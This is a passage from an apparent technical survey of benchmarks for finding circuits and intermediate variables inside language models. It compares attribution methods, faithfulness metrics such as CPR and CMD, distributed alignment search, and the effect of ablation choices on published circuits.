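| Arithmetic | 17 + 25 | Whether to carry a one |
| Multiple choice about an object's colour | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" | Position of the correct option, and the answer |
| School science questions (ARC) | Four-option questions | The same two variables |
| Facts about cities (RAVEL, second track only) | "Paris is on the continent of" | The city's continent, country or language |

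The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model is tested on every task, because explaining how a model does a task makes little sense if the model usually fails at it. GPT-2 small, for instance, is tested only on the indirect-object task.

The first track uses the difference $m$ between the logits of the correct answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

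$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. Researchers calculate $f$ for circuits that range from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot it against circuit size. The area under this curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best. If $f$ were 0.6 for half the range of sizes and 1.4 for the other half, the CPR would be 1.0, but the CMD would be 0.4. CPR rewards circuits that favour the right answer, while CMD rewards circuits that behave like the full model.

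Mueller and colleagues also trained one network to follow a known indirect-object circuit, as in InterpBench. For this network, they report the probability that a random edge from the circuit has a higher score than a random edge from outside it. Guessing should give about 0.5. The next table compares these results with CMD on ordinary models:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Easy science, Llama |
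|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best overall on the ordinary models. But on the network with a known circuit, it scored no better than information flow routes, which had by far the worst CMD of the non-random methods on three of the four ordinary tests. Information flow routes keeps an edge if one component's output resembles the next one's input, and it makes no interventions. So a method that is good at finding circuits that reproduce the answer isn't necessarily as good at finding the edges of a known circuit. However, only one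 network was used for the known-circuit test, and random scores came out at 0.44, so small differences in that column mean little.

Exact edge patching scored below chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. It also tests each edge separately, and the results don't always predict what happens when many edges change together.

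### Later entries and scores above 1

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered the first track, and one of them averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a version of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG scores. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this raised the CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. The same method has a CMD of 0.03. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43. One set must exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer, while the other closely matches the model's behavior.

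Another team resampled the training examples and dropped edges whose scores changed sign. With this filter and two other changes to edge selection, they got a CMD of 0.08 or less on eight of the nine model-task combinations they entered, and 0.45 on the ninth. The filter could cause problems for sub-tasks, however. In the previous section's sampling example, the network needs neuron v, but the filter would remove it because its average score often changes sign between samples.

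In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues, in *Matryoshka Attribution*, reported a much higher score. Their method learns one score $s_e$ for each component or edge $e$. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size $k$ and computes the mask

$$\alpha_e = \sigma(s_e + c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $c_k$ is the number that makes the mask's entries sum to $k$. Three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for $k = 2$. Each component's value rises with $k$, so smaller circuits are nested inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. The method then mixes each activation with its value from the counterfactual prompt, in proportion to the mask, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer.

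This method leads the benchmark's first track with an average CPR of 5.6, while the runner-up has 1.95. It isn't entered in the second track. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit size, the circuits favour the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does. The method is therefore very good at finding components that push towards the right answer, but its circuits describe the full model poorly, because the full model favours that answer much less strongly.

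Arora and colleagues criticise CPR themselves. Faithfulness values far above 1 at some circuit sizes can offset low values at others. The score also depends mostly on large circuits. A random ranking gets about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the edges to all of them. Circuits with less than 10% of the edges account for only about a tenth of the area, although these are the ones people might be able to understand.

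They propose a second measure, compactness, which counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, their method's lead over integrated gradients disappears for some types of component. The method can regain the lead if training draws small circuits more often, but this lowers its CPR.

### Benchmarking searches for a named variable

The second track is closer to the problem of finding a sub-task. Researchers start with a causal model that contains an intermediate variable, then look for features of the language model's activations that play the same role. In 17 + 25 = 42, for example, the variable could be the carried one. If we replace only the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the causal model's answer becomes 32. The score is the share of such replacements for which the language model gives the causal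 model's answer when the chosen features are replaced in the same way. For the indirect-object task, the score is an error in logits instead.

In the multiple-choice tasks, the position of the correct option is an intermediate result, and its letter is the final output. To separate the two, researchers use a second question with different letters and the correct option in a different position. Replacing the original position with the one from the second question should make the model choose the original question's letter at the new position. Replacing the answer instead should make the model produce the second question's letter.

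The benchmark compares distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions using the causal model, with features that need no labels to create. These include single neurons and the features of existing sparse autoencoders. For Llama-3.1, the accuracies averaged over layers are as follows, with the best layer in parentheses:

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole vector |
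|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: final answer | 94% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 80% (99%) | 77% (100%) |
| Multiple choice: position | 77% (91%) | 66% (73%) | 58% (65%) | 46% (68%) |
| Easy science: position | 74% (84%) | 69% (82%) | 55% (67%) | 47% (72%) |
| City's country | 58% (64%) | 53% (59%) | 50% (57%) | 47% (53%) |
| Carry in addition | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) | 38% (55%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS has the highest average in every row, as expected, because it is the only method that uses the causal model to create its directions. More importantly, sparse autoencoder features did worse than single neurons, so these autoencoders didn't supply better candidates for the variables that researchers had in mind. Neurons aren't necessarily good units either, since DAS improves on them by combining several.

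The comparison also gives label-free features an advantage they would not have in a real search. Mueller and colleagues used the causal model to train a mask that selects which neurons or autoencoder features to patch. Someone who didn't know about the variable would have to choose without that model. But a sparse autoencoder might have features for steps that nobody has proposed, and these would not raise its benchmark score.

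Gemma-2's scores for the carry are no better than chance, and Llama-3.1's are only slightly better. The models may represent the carry in a nonlinear way, or they may not compute it at all. Ameisen and colleagues found separate paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the last digit and the approximate size of a sum, which suggests that a model can add without the method taught at school. The benchmark's causal models are hypotheses, so a low score could mean that a method missed the variable or that the model doesn't contain it. Distinguishing between the two requires a network built to contain the variable.

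The only team in this track of the competition added nonlinear functions to the training of DAS, which raised the average accuracy for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. The simpler of the team's two versions scored 53% for the carry, about the same as ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps can find variables the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues had shown. The more complex version uses its extra layers only during training, which may reduce this risk. The two versions also had similar scores on the tasks where both have results.

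### Comparing the two tracks

The benchmark's scores don't show how much harder it is to find an intermediate step than to trace the final answer. A CMD of 0.01 and an accuracy of 77% are on different scales. CMD is an area, for which random circuits score about 0.7. Accuracy is the share of replacements that succeed, and the level expected by chance depends on the variable. Researchers also have different information in each track. In the first, they have the correct answers and suitable counterfactual pairs. In the second, they also have a causal model that predicts the result of every replacement. Converting the scores to a common scale wouldn't make the comparison possible, because neither track tests what happens when the intermediate variable is unknown.

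The second track's multiple-choice tasks include both an intermediate variable and the final answer, so the two can be compared on a single scale. In Llama-3.1, the best layer for the final answer scored 99% or 100% with every method in the table. For the intermediate variable, which is the answer's position, the best layer scored 91% with DAS and 65% with autoencoder features. The intermediate variable was therefore harder to isolate than the final answer, even though the researchers knew what it was.

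Qwen-2.5 doesn't show the same pattern. DAS reached 100% for the position and 95% for the answer, and replacing the whole vector reached 99% for both. The extra difficulty of an intermediate variable therefore seems to depend on the model. However, the colour task has only 50 questions in each test set, and the comparison doesn't measure the difficulty added by not knowing the variable.

### What a faithful circuit leaves unexplained

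Faithfulness scores depend only on which components a circuit keeps, so they can't detect mistakes about what those components compute. For example, a circuit with both neurons of the arithmetic network is perfectly faithful whether we correctly say that they hold a + b + c and a + b − c or wrongly say that u holds a + b and v holds c. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the computation.

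The researchers also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B on expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". A circuit with only 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges was 79.25% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. We can't tell from the accuracy whether the model works out the inner brackets first, as we might expect, or which edges would be responsible. They could examine only a small region of the circuit by hand.

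The score also depends heavily on how researchers remove everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues list six choices, such as whether to remove nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and whether to do so at every token. Each of the seven earlier studies that they reviewed had made a different combination of choices. They retested three published circuits:

| Circuit | Original result | Change to the test | New result |
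|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 87% of the full model's logit difference | Remove edges instead of attention heads | Close to 150% |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | 58% of answers correct (full model: 56%) | Keep the circuit only at the tokens it specifies | Much lower |
| Athletes' sports, Pythia 2.8B | Tested with average activations | Use activations from other prompts | 0% correct |

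In the first case, the original researchers described a circuit of specific connections but tested it by removing heads. This left every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those outside the circuit. The circuit they described is less faithful than the one they tested, since its score of 150% is further from 100% than the tested circuit's 87%. The average also hides large differences between prompts, some of which scored more than 10,000%.

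The original 87% also seems to depend on how many prompts the replacement activations are averaged over. Miller and colleagues could reproduce it only by averaging over about four prompts, and the score rose when they used more. A noisy average from a few prompts may push the model towards particular wrong answers, while an average over many prompts mostly removes information.

The third result shows that a circuit can seem to work under one test and fail completely under another. It doesn't refute the original claim, because those researchers wanted to find where the model recalls an athlete's sport, and ablating that part does destroy the model's performance.

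### Trying every subcircuit of a logic gate

Testing more inputs might show which of several faithful circuits is right. To check this, researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, and compared all possible subcircuits. As in the larger search by Méloux and colleagues, several gave the correct answer on all four inputs. Choosing the one with the fewest edges didn't identify a single circuit, because some had the same number of edges but different connections.

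They then tested other inputs by adding noise to the four standard ones or stretching them, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), where the answer should still be 1. In a network trained on noisy inputs, the two leading subcircuits remained too similar to tell apart. In another network, trained with almost no noise, the subcircuits differed more, but one did better on noisy inputs and another on stretched ones. Some subcircuits computed XOR more accurately than the full network on noisy inputs. Such a subcircuit would do well on a test of the task without accurately describing the network.

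The second network had learned the right answers near the four standard inputs but had not learned a sensible rule for other inputs. Agreement on familiar inputs therefore gave little information about how its subcircuits would behave on unfamiliar ones. This is a concern for language models too, because nobody knows the exact rule they should follow. These experiments compared only outputs, so interventions inside the networks might have revealed differences between the subcircuits.

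### From built networks to ordinary ones

Failure on a built network is a useful warning if the method and the answer key use the same kind of ablation. Success is weaker evidence, because built networks make sub-tasks easier to find. InterpBench assigns each attention head in a program to a head in the same layer of the network, and each MLP to an MLP, so a search over heads and MLPs starts with the right units. In an ordinary network, a variable could be spread over several components, as the sum is in the two-neuron network. The toy models in which parameter decomposition recovered known mechanisms are also simpler than language models.

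Results may not carry over even from one built network to another. Plain EAP did poorly on the 16 main InterpBench models, where EAP-IG was among the best methods. On the one known circuit in the later benchmark, plain EAP scored 0.73, between the two versions of EAP-IG. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different networks and test procedures. But they are a reason not to choose a method for an ordinary model just because it came first on one built network.

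A more relevant test would use a network that does several tasks and holds several known intermediate variables. Its builders could spread each variable across many neurons instead of giving it its own component. They could then give the network to other researchers without the causal model or the labels, and check whether those researchers find the variables, describe them correctly and report no steps that the network doesn't have.
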